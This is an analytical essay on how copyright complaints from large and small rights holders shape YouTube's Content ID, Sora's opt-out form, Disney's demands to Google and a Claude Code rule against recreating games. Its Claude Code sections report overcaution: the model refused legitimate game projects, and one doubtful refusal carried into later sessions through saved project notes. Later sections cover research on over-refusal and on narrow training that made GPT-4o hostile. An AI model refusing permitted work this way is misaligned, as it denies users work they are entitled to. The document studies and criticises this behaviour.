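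Content ID also lets its users earn money, and by the end of 2024 YouTube had paid them more than $12 billion. The web form can only get a video removed, so an independent singer whose song becomes popular in other people's videos can have those videos taken down but can't share in the revenue.

The singer can hire a distributor that has access to Content ID, such as CD Baby or TuneCore, for a fee or a share of the revenue. The number of approved companies therefore understates how many owners Content ID covers. But in *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnórsson and Peukert found that Content ID protects major labels' music more effectively than independent labels' music, and they mainly blame YouTube's access rules. In the fuller version of that work, Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded 4,000 copyrighted recordings. Content ID flagged about 94% of those from major labels and 57% of the others.

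The matching software identified the right recording in 98% of the flags, so it is not the main problem. Some independent labels may have decided that Content ID wasn't worth it, and the test couldn't distinguish them from labels that wanted access but couldn't get it.

### YouTube's reasons for limiting access

Google argues that opening Content ID to everyone would invite abuse. In the second half of 2023, its reviewers rejected removal requests for about 6% of the videos reported through the web form because the claim of ownership was probably false. Some claimants pretended to be celebrities, and others wanted to remove a competitor's video. The rate of attempted abuse was more than ten times the rate across YouTube's other removal tools. A false request through the form usually affects one or a few videos, while one bad reference file in Content ID can affect thousands.

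The second point is stronger than the first. The other removal tools don't include automatic Content ID claims, so the comparison doesn't show how often approved companies claim things they don't own. Arnórsson and colleagues found that some do. Of the 417 claims that Content ID made against their public-domain classical music, 81 named LatinAutorPerf as the claimant. One claim attributed a piece by Joseph Haydn, who died in 1809, to Béla Bartók, who died in 1945. They conclude that YouTube's checks are too weak to deter abuse, but that wider access to Content ID could make it worse.

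If YouTube had given Content ID access to everyone who used its web form in 2025, and 1% of them had each supplied a false reference file that matched 1,000 videos, there would have been about 3 million more wrongful claims. That is a serious number, but well below the roughly 8.7 million claims that uploaders overturned that year, when access was already restricted.

Arnórsson and colleagues suggest that YouTube could also let more small owners search for copies of their work, as Content ID does, but require stronger proof of ownership before anyone can block a video or take its revenue.

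YouTube seems to treat a valid removal request from a small owner much like one from a large owner. In late 2023 it removed 86.3% of the videos reported through its public form and 98.6% of those reported through a form for Content ID partners. Excluding requests that reviewers considered abusive or invalid, the rates were 98.8% and 99.9%. This comparison relies on YouTube's own reviewers, who may examine a stranger's request more sceptically than a partner's. But it suggests that large owners' main advantage on YouTube is in finding copies and earning money from them.

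### A singer whose own recording disappeared

False claims can do the most damage to people who have no contact at YouTube. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) describes the case of Samantha Shokin, who recorded a 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" during the pandemic. Her video had about 125,000 views when YouTube removed it in October 2026 because a company called Media Nov Records had claimed the copyright.

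Shokin sent two counter-notices, and YouTube rejected both, saying it was unclear "whether you have a valid reason". It told her to contact the claimant, but Media Nov didn't answer her emails and she couldn't find a working phone number. According to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026), after 404 Media contacted the company, Media Nov blamed its spam folder and asked Shokin to prove that she owned the recording. Minutes later it withdrew its takedown request, saying the video had not "generated revenue or received views". The video was back about a day later.

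Media Nov told 404 Media that it runs 500 channels. The ones the reporters examined combined AI-generated pictures with repetitive electronic music. Its website dates the company to 1996, but corporate records date it to 2025. Media Nov says it has rights in the music, and it mentioned an arrangement that the composer Philip Koutev popularised in 1963. That could matter, because a singer can own a recording and still need permission for the arrangement. But Media Nov didn't answer when 404 Media asked which work in its catalogue had led to the complaint.

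Restricting access to Content ID did not protect Shokin, because Media Nov used a removal request instead. Her case supports Google's warning about tools that many people can use. It also shows that YouTube can be stricter with the person disputing a removal than with the person requesting it. In late 2023, YouTube forwarded only 21% of counter-notices to the claimant, while 86% of web form requests led to a removal.

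Shokin had more success with an earlier claim. She had discovered that a company called Loopmasters was selling her voice in a sample pack, and that one song using it had millions of views. The distributor apologised, said it hadn't known and gave her royalties. A small claimant can therefore succeed without a lawsuit, at least against a company that responds to complaints.

A false claim against an AI service would be harder to discover. If Media Nov persuaded a music generator to refuse requests for "Bre Petrunko", no video would disappear and nobody would receive a notice, so Shokin might never find out that another company had claimed the song.

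### Complaining in public

YouTubers who can't get an answer often make a video about it. Of the 135 such videos that Hallinan and colleagues studied, 115 alleged a false claim. Sixty-seven videos complained about claims filed by hand and 34 about automatic ones, although the automatic system, Content ID, made 98% of all claims in early 2022. Manual claims may draw more complaints because they more often remove the video and put a strike on the channel.

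The videos Hallinan and colleagues collected include stories of YouTube reversing a decision after a creator went public. They did not measure how often YouTube responded, and they say more research is needed on how often such reversals happen and for whom. A response rate from these videos would be hard to interpret, because someone whose problem YouTube fixes after one email has no reason to make a video, and a search is less likely to find a video that nobody watched.

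Large claimants do seem to get more protection. YouTube gives its biggest creators official channels for complaints, while a small creator usually has to go viral or get a bigger creator's attention. *YouTube Doesn't Care About Creators* (Reynolds and Hallinan, 2023), an earlier study of 250 videos about YouTube's decisions, found 74 that complained about poor communication. Many creators said they had to use Twitter to force a reply. Shokin similarly got her video back through a journalist.

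### Sora's opt-out form

OpenAI gave rights holders a form for opting out of Sora 2. Barkin explains in *OpenAI's “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* that an owner could ask OpenAI to block a specific character or flag a particular video. The form did not accept requests to block an owner's entire catalog.

This rule may favor large owners, even though they have more requests to file. If each request takes ten minutes, a studio with 600 characters needs 100 hours, while an illustrator with three characters needs half an hour. But 100 hours of a paralegal's time costs a studio very little compared with a film, and the illustrator first has to learn that the form exists. OpenAI told studios and talent agencies about its policy, and Barkin worries that it didn't inform smaller creators.

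Large claimants could also ignore the form's limits. Disney wrote to OpenAI that it didn't have to opt out, and users soon found that Sora refused to generate some Disney characters. An illustrator could send the same letter, but OpenAI would have much less reason to fear a lawsuit.

Even so, size alone did not get a character blocked. Sora kept generating Nintendo's Mario, and Gemini kept drawing Universal's Shrek, after both had begun refusing Disney's characters. This suggests that complaining also matters, and large companies are better equipped to complain.

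Nobody seems to have published how many forms OpenAI received or accepted. Without those figures, it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI ignored small owners or few of them submitted forms.

### Disney's licence and its letter to Google

On 11 December 2025, Disney and OpenAI announced a deal to let people create Disney characters with ChatGPT and Sora. Disney planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and show some of the Sora videos on Disney+. Disney's letter to Google, which became public the same day, covered many characters at once, whereas Sora's form took one at a time. According to Android Authority's *Disney tells Google to stop using its characters in AI images* (2025), the letter demanded that Google's AI tools stop producing Disney's copyrighted characters, including those from Pixar, *Star Wars* and Marvel.

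ChatGPT had been refusing to draw Disney's characters, while Gemini drew them. Together, the deal and the letter would have reversed this, so a parent could have gotten an Elsa birthday card from ChatGPT but not from Gemini.

When a licence favours one company, a refusal can depend on a business deal as well as on what the picture shows. Such licences are not unusual, and Disney also decides which manufacturers may sell Elsa dolls. The investment in OpenAI would have given Disney more reason to favour the company, because a shareholder benefits when OpenAI's competitors can't offer the same characters.

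Gemini began refusing to generate many Disney characters. Disney's licensing deal with OpenAI fell through after OpenAI decided to close Sora, so the public never got a licensed alternative.

A small owner could hardly have made such a deal. Negotiating a licence costs an AI company roughly the same whether it covers one character or hundreds. If the legal work costs $20,000, the company pays $100 per character to license 200 from a studio, but $20,000 to license one from an illustrator. Small owners would probably need an agency to license their work together, much as CD Baby gives musicians access to Content ID.

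Large owners don't always have the stronger bargaining position, though. Cooper expects the need for many licences to favour huge platforms, which could then dictate terms to the owners. When Universal Music withdrew its songs from TikTok during a payment dispute in 2024, many of its artists objected because they needed the publicity.

### Artists who never complained

One OpenAI rule protects some of the smallest rights holders whether or not they complain. In September 2023, OpenAI announced that its image generator DALL-E 3 would decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. It kept that restriction when it gave ChatGPT a new image generator in March 2025. By March 2026, it also said it blocked Sora music that imitated living artists.

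An artist can benefit from the rule without hiring a lawyer, registering a copyright or contacting the company. The rule also goes further than US copyright law, which doesn't protect style. Disney had to complain for months before Google blocked its characters, while a painter who has never heard of DALL-E gets some protection automatically. This is good evidence against the idea that AI companies only protect owners who can threaten them.

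OpenAI's policy on imitating artistic styles favoured individual living artists over a famous studio. In 2025 the company said that ChatGPT could still imitate the broader style of a studio, and users made huge numbers of pictures that looked like Studio Ghibli's films. Ghibli's co-founder Hayao Miyazaki is a living artist, so the distinction between living artists and studios isn't very clear.

The rule may protect little-known artists less well in practice. If the system doesn't recognise a name as an artist's, it may not refuse. It probably can't imitate that artist from the name alone, but a user can upload a few of the artist's pictures and ask for another like them. The rule also covers only style, so an illustrator who wants to stop copies of a character needs some other protection.

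Individual artists may have helped to bring the rule about. Three of them sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt in January 2023, eight months before OpenAI's announcement, and many others had complained publicly. If OpenAI was responding to them, small claimants together won a concession that few could have won alone. But it was also an easy concession for OpenAI to make. The company probably loses few customers by refusing to imitate living painters by name, because users can often describe the style instead.

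### Fame and the size of the owner

A test showing that AI services refuse Disney's characters more often than an illustrator's wouldn't prove favouritism. More people ask for Elsa, so requests for her lead to more refusals even if the refusal rate is the same for every character. Comparing rates instead of totals corrects for this, but Elsa's rate may still be higher because the filter was trained on many pictures of her and recognises her more easily.

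Suppose a filter refuses 80% of requests for famous characters and 20% of requests for obscure ones, regardless of who owns them. If 90% of the studio characters in a test are famous and only 10% of the independent ones are, the filter will refuse 74% of requests for studio characters and 26% of requests for independent ones, a 48-point gap caused entirely by the difference in fame.

Arnórsson and colleagues addressed the same problem in music by accounting for each recording's popularity on Spotify. Popular recordings were more likely to be flagged, but this explained only a small part of the major labels' advantage. For a recording of average popularity, Content ID flagged about 90% of major-label uploads and 58% of the others. The gap was wider for obscure recordings. Their estimates imply a gap of about 43 percentage points for a recording 25 points below average on Spotify's 100-point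 popularity scale, and 22 for one 25 points above average.

Hoag and colleagues found that fame made little difference to how often image generators refused a name, but they didn't compare large owners with small ones.

A better test would pair characters who are equally famous but whose owners differ greatly in size. For example, a tester could pair Sans, a skeleton from the 2015 video game *Undertale* who belongs to the game's creator, Toby Fox, with a Disney character whom people search for about as often. The two should also be equally easy to draw, which the tester could check by requesting both from a model that refuses nothing. If a service refused the Disney character much more often across many such pairs, fame would no longer be a good explanation.

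Comparing characters of similar fame would show only whether companies treat them differently because of who owns them. It would leave out the protection a large studio gets from making its characters famous. Disney spends heavily on making children recognise Elsa, and if filters then detect her as a result, Disney is better protected than an illustrator even though nobody favoured it. Measuring who ends up with more protection therefore requires a comparison that doesn't match characters by fame.

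The test would also have to record who complained. An AI company might treat every complaint equally and still block more of Disney's characters because Disney writes more letters. By the cost argument, a small owner who does write could succeed easily, since few users would miss the character.

The most direct test would be to have owners of different sizes send AI companies the same kind of request, then count how many characters the companies block for each owner. If companies grant 80% of large owners' requests and 50% of small owners', about 40 owners in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. Studios are unlikely to take part, but AI companies could produce the figures from their own records. YouTube already publishes how many removal requests it accepts through each of its forms.

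## Do complaints change the written rules for model behaviour?

An AI company that gives in to a complaint can just add a name to a filter, rewrite its *behaviour specification* (the public document that describes how its models should behave), or train its next model to refuse. Outsiders can see some of these changes much more easily than others.

| Where the company makes the change | What outsiders can see |
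|---|---|
| Filter | Which requests fail, but not the list or the reason, unless a regulator or a leak reveals them |
| System prompt | The exact wording, if the company publishes it or a user extracts it |
| Training | How the new model behaves, mixed with the effects of everything else that changed |
| Behaviour specification or usage policy | The full text and its dated versions, but not how staff apply it |

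Most changes that followed complaints seem to have been to filters. OpenAI never announced which names ChatGPT would not write, and the public learned about its blocklist for personal data mainly from Canadian regulators. The clearest example of a rule being added and then changed is in a system prompt, because a user found the text.

### Two sentences about video games

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, writes and tests programs that users describe in ordinary language. In autumn 2026 hobbyists were using it to rebuild commercial video games, often to run them in a web browser or on a different machine. GamesRadar+'s *Amid Steam's battle with AI clones, Claude stops users from "recreating" games* describes a PC version of the PlayStation game *Bloodborne* whose credits showed that Claude had helped with almost every part of it. Bhutia's *Why Anthropic Stopped Claude From Cloning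 Games* describes another project, which let Spider-Man swing through Batman's Gotham.

Around 27 October, Anthropic added two sentences to the system prompt that Claude Code uses with the model Opus 5.5. They instructed Claude to build original games, games in a genre and games based on the user's own designs, but not "a recreation of a specific existing game", even under a new name. A YouTuber called Chasm found the rule and posted it on X. Parreno (2026) reports in *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* that Chasm said the rule came from Anthropic's servers and that users had no setting to turn it off. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, which is probably why a user could read the instruction.

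Addy Osmani, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed the rule on 30 October. He explained in a post, printed in *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026), that "using Claude to infringe IP is against our usage policy". He was replying to Chasm, so Anthropic might have said nothing if nobody had found the text. Two days later, *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the rule was missing from Claude Code's changelog, the list of changes Anthropic publishes with each version.

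A usage policy tells customers what they may do with a product. Anthropic's policy already prohibited infringement, so the company could give the model a new instruction without changing any published rule.

The instruction was also broader than the reason Osmani gave for it. US copyright protects a game's code, pictures, music and text, but not its rules of play. In 2012 a federal court in New Jersey ruled against the maker of a *Tetris* clone because it copied the look of the original, such as the style of its pieces and the size of its board. A version with the same rules and a different look might have been lawful. Claude Code's instruction didn't distinguish between the two. Taken literally, it covered chess, which nobody owns, and the puzzle game *2048*, whose creator released the code under a licence that lets anyone copy it. Nobody seems to have reported a refusal over chess, and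 Claude may well not have applied the instruction literally.

### A developer of board wargames

The clearest complaint about the rule came from the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who builds personalised digital versions of board wargames for clients. On 30 October the owner wrote on Claude Code's public GitHub page that Claude was refusing this work. Constantin quotes the owner's complaint that a rule against games "cannot tell the difference between piracy and commissioned professional work". Anthropic's support bot replied that the policy applied to all customers without exception. Staff later received both of the owner's support tickets, and the owner filed an appeal.

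Whether Claude was wrong to refuse depends on which rights the clients held. Buying a boxed wargame doesn't give someone the right to adapt its map and artwork. One commenter made roughly this point, arguing that the work was no different from any other unauthorised version unless the rights holders had commissioned it. If the clients held the rights, the refusals blocked lawful work. Even if they didn't, a digital version that used only the game's rules, with new artwork and text, might be legal. Claude could not have determined this from the code, which is why the developer asked Anthropic for a way to verify professionals.

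The developer's account also makes it less certain that the rule caused the refusals. Claude kept working on the wargames after the rule reportedly arrived, and began refusing only after the developer asked it to check whether the rule affected these projects. It then continued to refuse in new sessions on the same code. Another commenter suggested that Claude was finding a record of the earlier refusal in the project's saved notes or history, in which case later sessions were following one doubtful refusal.

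Other refusals that month probably had nothing to do with copyright, though a programmer who sees only a refusal can easily blame the wrong rule. Claude Code's security safeguards flagged one developer's anti-cheating code and another's security review of their own game. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*, an early report on the dispute, suggested that the game rule might also explain why Claude was declining harmless reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works), but acknowledged that the timing of the two restrictions might be a coincidence.

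### Did a games company complain?

On 26 October, the day before the rule probably appeared, *Microsoft And Epic Games Suddenly Agree That AI Is Theft* (Parker, 2026) reported that game companies had sent hundreds of DMCA notices about AI-made copies. Epic Games had objected to a browser version of *Fortnite*, and Microsoft to versions of *Minecraft*, *Halo* and *Call of Duty*, but small studios' games were the main targets. GitHub's public log for October included notices over *Slay the Spire 2*, *RimWorld* and *Celeste*.

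Grayson (2026) also reports, in *Game Developers Fear That Thieving AI Vibecoders Will Make Free Game Demos*, that two small studios cancelled public trials of unfinished games because they feared that somebody would copy the game and release it first. One of them, Digital Sun, wrote that "we hope platforms keep strengthening protections for original work". According to Tom's Hardware, extortionists had threatened to clone some developers' demos unless they were paid.

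None of this coverage reports a complaint to Anthropic. A takedown notice goes to whoever hosts the copied file, which was usually GitHub or another website, so the notices put Anthropic under no legal obligation. Anthropic could still learn of the complaints from the news or from the notices themselves, because GitHub publishes those it receives.

A games company may still have sent Anthropic a private letter of complaint before 27 October. If someone initially puts the chance of such a letter at 50%, and thinks journalists would have had a 20% chance of finding out about it, the absence of any report should lower their estimate only to about 44%. Outsiders heard about Disney's letter to Google partly because Disney wanted them to, and a company that relies on Claude for its own programming might prefer to complain quietly.

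Anthropic had enough reason to act even without a letter of complaint. *Anthropic may be cracking down on use of Claude to remake popular games* (Takahashi, 2026) suggested that the company wanted to reduce its exposure to copyright claims. Two sentences telling Claude not to copy games took little effort to write, and after *Cox* they would help Anthropic's lawyers argue that the company had not encouraged infringement. They might also help against a claim of vicarious liability.

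Concern for game developers could have mattered too. *Claude Code 2.1.317放宽游戏开发限制* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes Osmani as wanting to help developers make original work while protecting the intellectual property of those who had already made games. Both groups are potential customers, and a programmer may belong to both, using Claude to build a game while worrying that somebody else will use Claude to copy it.

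On the public evidence, Anthropic most likely acted on complaints it expected to receive. This weakens the view that rights holders must demand each restriction. The rule also gave small owners an unusual benefit because it protected every existing game equally, so the makers of *Celeste* did not have to write to Anthropic or prove that they could afford to sue.

### Programmers get the rule narrowed

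Users complained directly to Anthropic and quickly got a rule changed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* described heavy criticism from programmers by 2 November. Two days later, by Beijing time, Osmani announced a revised rule in version 2.1.317 of Claude Code and admitted that the first one had been too broad. Claude had been refusing requests from people who mentioned an existing game only to explain how they wanted their own to play.

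Under the revised rule, a user can name an existing game as a model for a new game's mechanics. If the user asks for a copy, Claude still refuses but offers to build something original with a similar feel. *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes Osmani acknowledging that Claude had resisted "game projects it should have just built".

The episode took about eight days, whereas Gemini's refusals of Disney characters became known at least 52 days after Disney's letter to Google. The comparison overstates the programmers' influence, since Anthropic only had to edit a prompt and Google probably had to build a filter. Still, the episode is evidence against the idea that complaints always make models stricter. Programmers pay for Claude Code, made specific objections, and could switch to a competitor's tool the same day, so they had much more influence than a parent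 who can't get a free Elsa birthday card.

The programmers also asked for something that took very little away from rights holders. A rule against making other matching games gave the owner of *Candy Crush* protection it has no legal right to. The wargame developer went further and wanted permission to recreate particular existing games for clients. The revised rule does not obviously allow this, and the coverage does not mention any way to verify professionals. Osmani did ask developers to report cases in which Claude wrongly refused to work on their own games. This is a kind of appeal, but it depends on one employee's attention, and the support bot had told the wargame developer something quite different.

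People who want to keep old games playable gained little. Bhutia mentions an estimate that about 87% of games released before 2010 are "critically endangered". A hobbyist who wants to run one on a modern computer usually has to recreate that specific game, which Claude still declines to do. Much of this work may infringe copyright, but the owner of a game that has been off sale for 20 years often has no sales to lose.

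### Can training on one refusal cause others?

Anthropic could fix the games rule in a week because it was written in a prompt. A refusal trained into the model is harder to undo, and it may lead the model to refuse other requests too.

The best-known evidence that narrow training can have broad effects comes from a different subject. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the model wrote insecure computer code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. They also trained a model on the same sort of code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and that model did not become hostile.

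This suggests that a model can learn different lessons from the same behaviour, depending on the apparent reason for it. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for Elsa without giving a reason, the model might learn to avoid Disney, cartoons, or anything with an owner. But Betley and colleagues trained the model to do something harmful and did not study refusals, so their 20% figure cannot be used to predict how far a copyright refusal would spread.

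In an older and more relevant experiment from 2023, Federico Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 examples of safe answers to a training set of about 20,000 ordinary ones. A few hundred made the model much safer, but with too many it began refusing harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones, such as how to kill a computer process. The examples concerned safety in general, not a single narrow subject.

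Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in 13 open chat models, refusals of many kinds depended on a single pattern in the model's internal calculations. Removing the pattern made the models answer dangerous requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. If every refusal uses the same pattern, training that strengthens it for requests involving Elsa could also strengthen it for other requests. But Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that refusals can depend on several independent patterns, which would make it easier to train one kind of refusal without affecting the rest.

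Filters can be kept much narrower, at least for some subjects. In 2025 Anthropic tested a set of filters designed to block help with chemical weapons and other dangerous material. They raised the refusal rate on a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Copyright is a harder subject because most people who mention Elsa have an innocent reason to, whereas very few people have an innocent reason to ask about making nerve gas.

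A small side effect of training can cause many refusals if it affects common requests. Suppose training raises a model's refusal rate for requests for Elsa from 5% to 95%, and for other fairy-tale queens by three percentage points. If users ask for the other queens 40 times as often, then for every 1,000 requests for Elsa, the model will refuse 900 more requests for her and 1,200 more for the other queens. A company that tested only Elsa would miss more than half of the new refusals.

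No published experiment of this kind appears to cover copyright. A developer could run one by training two copies of the same model, one with the Elsa refusals and one without. It would then ask both for Elsa, other Disney characters, the queen in Hans Christian Andersen's public-domain story *The Snow Queen* (1844), and a card for a child called Elsa. Since the copies would differ only in the Elsa refusals, any extra refusals of Andersen's queen would come from that training.

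The Claude Code episode shows, however, that a model can apply a narrow rule too broadly even without being trained on it. The prompt explicitly permitted games in an existing genre, but Claude still refused some of them.

### What the published specifications say about creators

OpenAI has had a rule about creators since the first version of its behaviour specification, the Model Spec, in May 2024. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary from that time, lists "Respect creators and their rights" among the basic rules, next to obeying the law and protecting privacy. Under this rule, the model should respect intellectual property while still trying to help the user. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the lyrics of a copyrighted song, and the model should decline to provide the full text and offer a summary of the song's themes.

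The rule on creators was still in OpenAI's Model Spec in early 2025. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists it as a platform rule, so neither users nor businesses building on OpenAI's models can override it. Under the same version, models were also supposed to assume good intentions and refuse only when a rule required it. This protects users from refusals based on vague suspicion, but it helps little with a parody of Elsa, because the model first has to decide whether the rule on creators applies.

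Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, is more explicit about lawful uses. Under it, Claude should care about creators' rights and not help infringe them, but also recognise that most engagement with existing work, including analysis, brief quotation and parody, can be legitimate. The constitution treats excessive caution as having real downsides and never as automatically safe. When Claude is unsure about a request, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. For a birthday card request, those people would include many parents and the occasional seller of pirated T-shirts.

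Anthropic also explained in the constitution why it generally prefers to give Claude reasons instead of rigid rules. If it trained Claude to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. Betley's experiment raises the same worry that training on one behaviour can affect others. The two sentences about games were the kind of rule Anthropic had said it was wary of, because they gave no reason and made no exception for a game whose owner permits copies. Within days, Anthropic had to correct the results.

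Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that rights holders helped to write its specification. OpenAI promised in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* to keep revising the text in response to "feedback from stakeholders", which could include film studios, users or almost anyone else. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, and changed some of the passages they disagreed with. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and from earlier versions of Claude. Rights holders could still have influenced the specifications through the companies' lawyers, who would have known about the lawsuits.

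### The Model Spec before and after Sora

The dispute over Sora 2 offers a rough test of whether complaints change the written rules. Altman promised rights holders more control over their characters on 3 October 2025, and a new version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is dated 27 October, 24 days later. If the studios' complaints had changed the rules, that version would have been an obvious place for a sentence about characters or opt-ins.

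The main additions to the specification were about mental health. OpenAI extended its section on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, and added a section on supporting users' relationships with other people. The rule on creators seems not to have changed. In the same month that OpenAI reversed its policy on film characters, it rewrote its specification on a subject over which the parents of Adam Raine had sued it in August. The lawsuit may not have caused the revision, since OpenAI had also been consulting mental health specialists. But the contrast with the rule on creators shows that the company was willing to revise the document quickly when it thought the text fell short.

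OpenAI may not have thought it needed to change its written rule on copyright. "Respect creators and their rights" is general enough to fit both a service that refuses only complete song lyrics and one that refuses every cartoon character, so OpenAI could move from opt-out towards opt-in without contradicting it. The Model Spec is also mainly about conversational models, and OpenAI controlled Sora largely through filters and its policies for users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "our formal framework for model behavior", but the company's biggest concession to film studios required no change to it.

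Complaints may have had more influence on the original wording. By May 2024 several groups of authors and The New York Times had sued OpenAI, and music publishers had sued Anthropic over lyrics, the example OpenAI chose. GEMA did not sue OpenAI over lyrics until that November, so OpenAI had at least anticipated the problem. But any large company would probably tell its model to respect copyright even if nobody had sued, so the timing of such a general rule is weak evidence that the lawsuits produced it.

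No known complaint from a particular rights holder has changed the wording of either specification. Where rights holders have had a visible effect, they have changed how strictly a company applies a principle it had already published, usually through a filter or a prompt. The dated versions of the Model Spec therefore don't show what happened to film characters in October 2025. A public changelog for prompts and filters would be much more informative, even if it gave only the date, the kind of request affected and whether an outside complaint had led to the change. Anthropic already publishes a changelog for Claude Code, and the rule about games could have been an entry in it.
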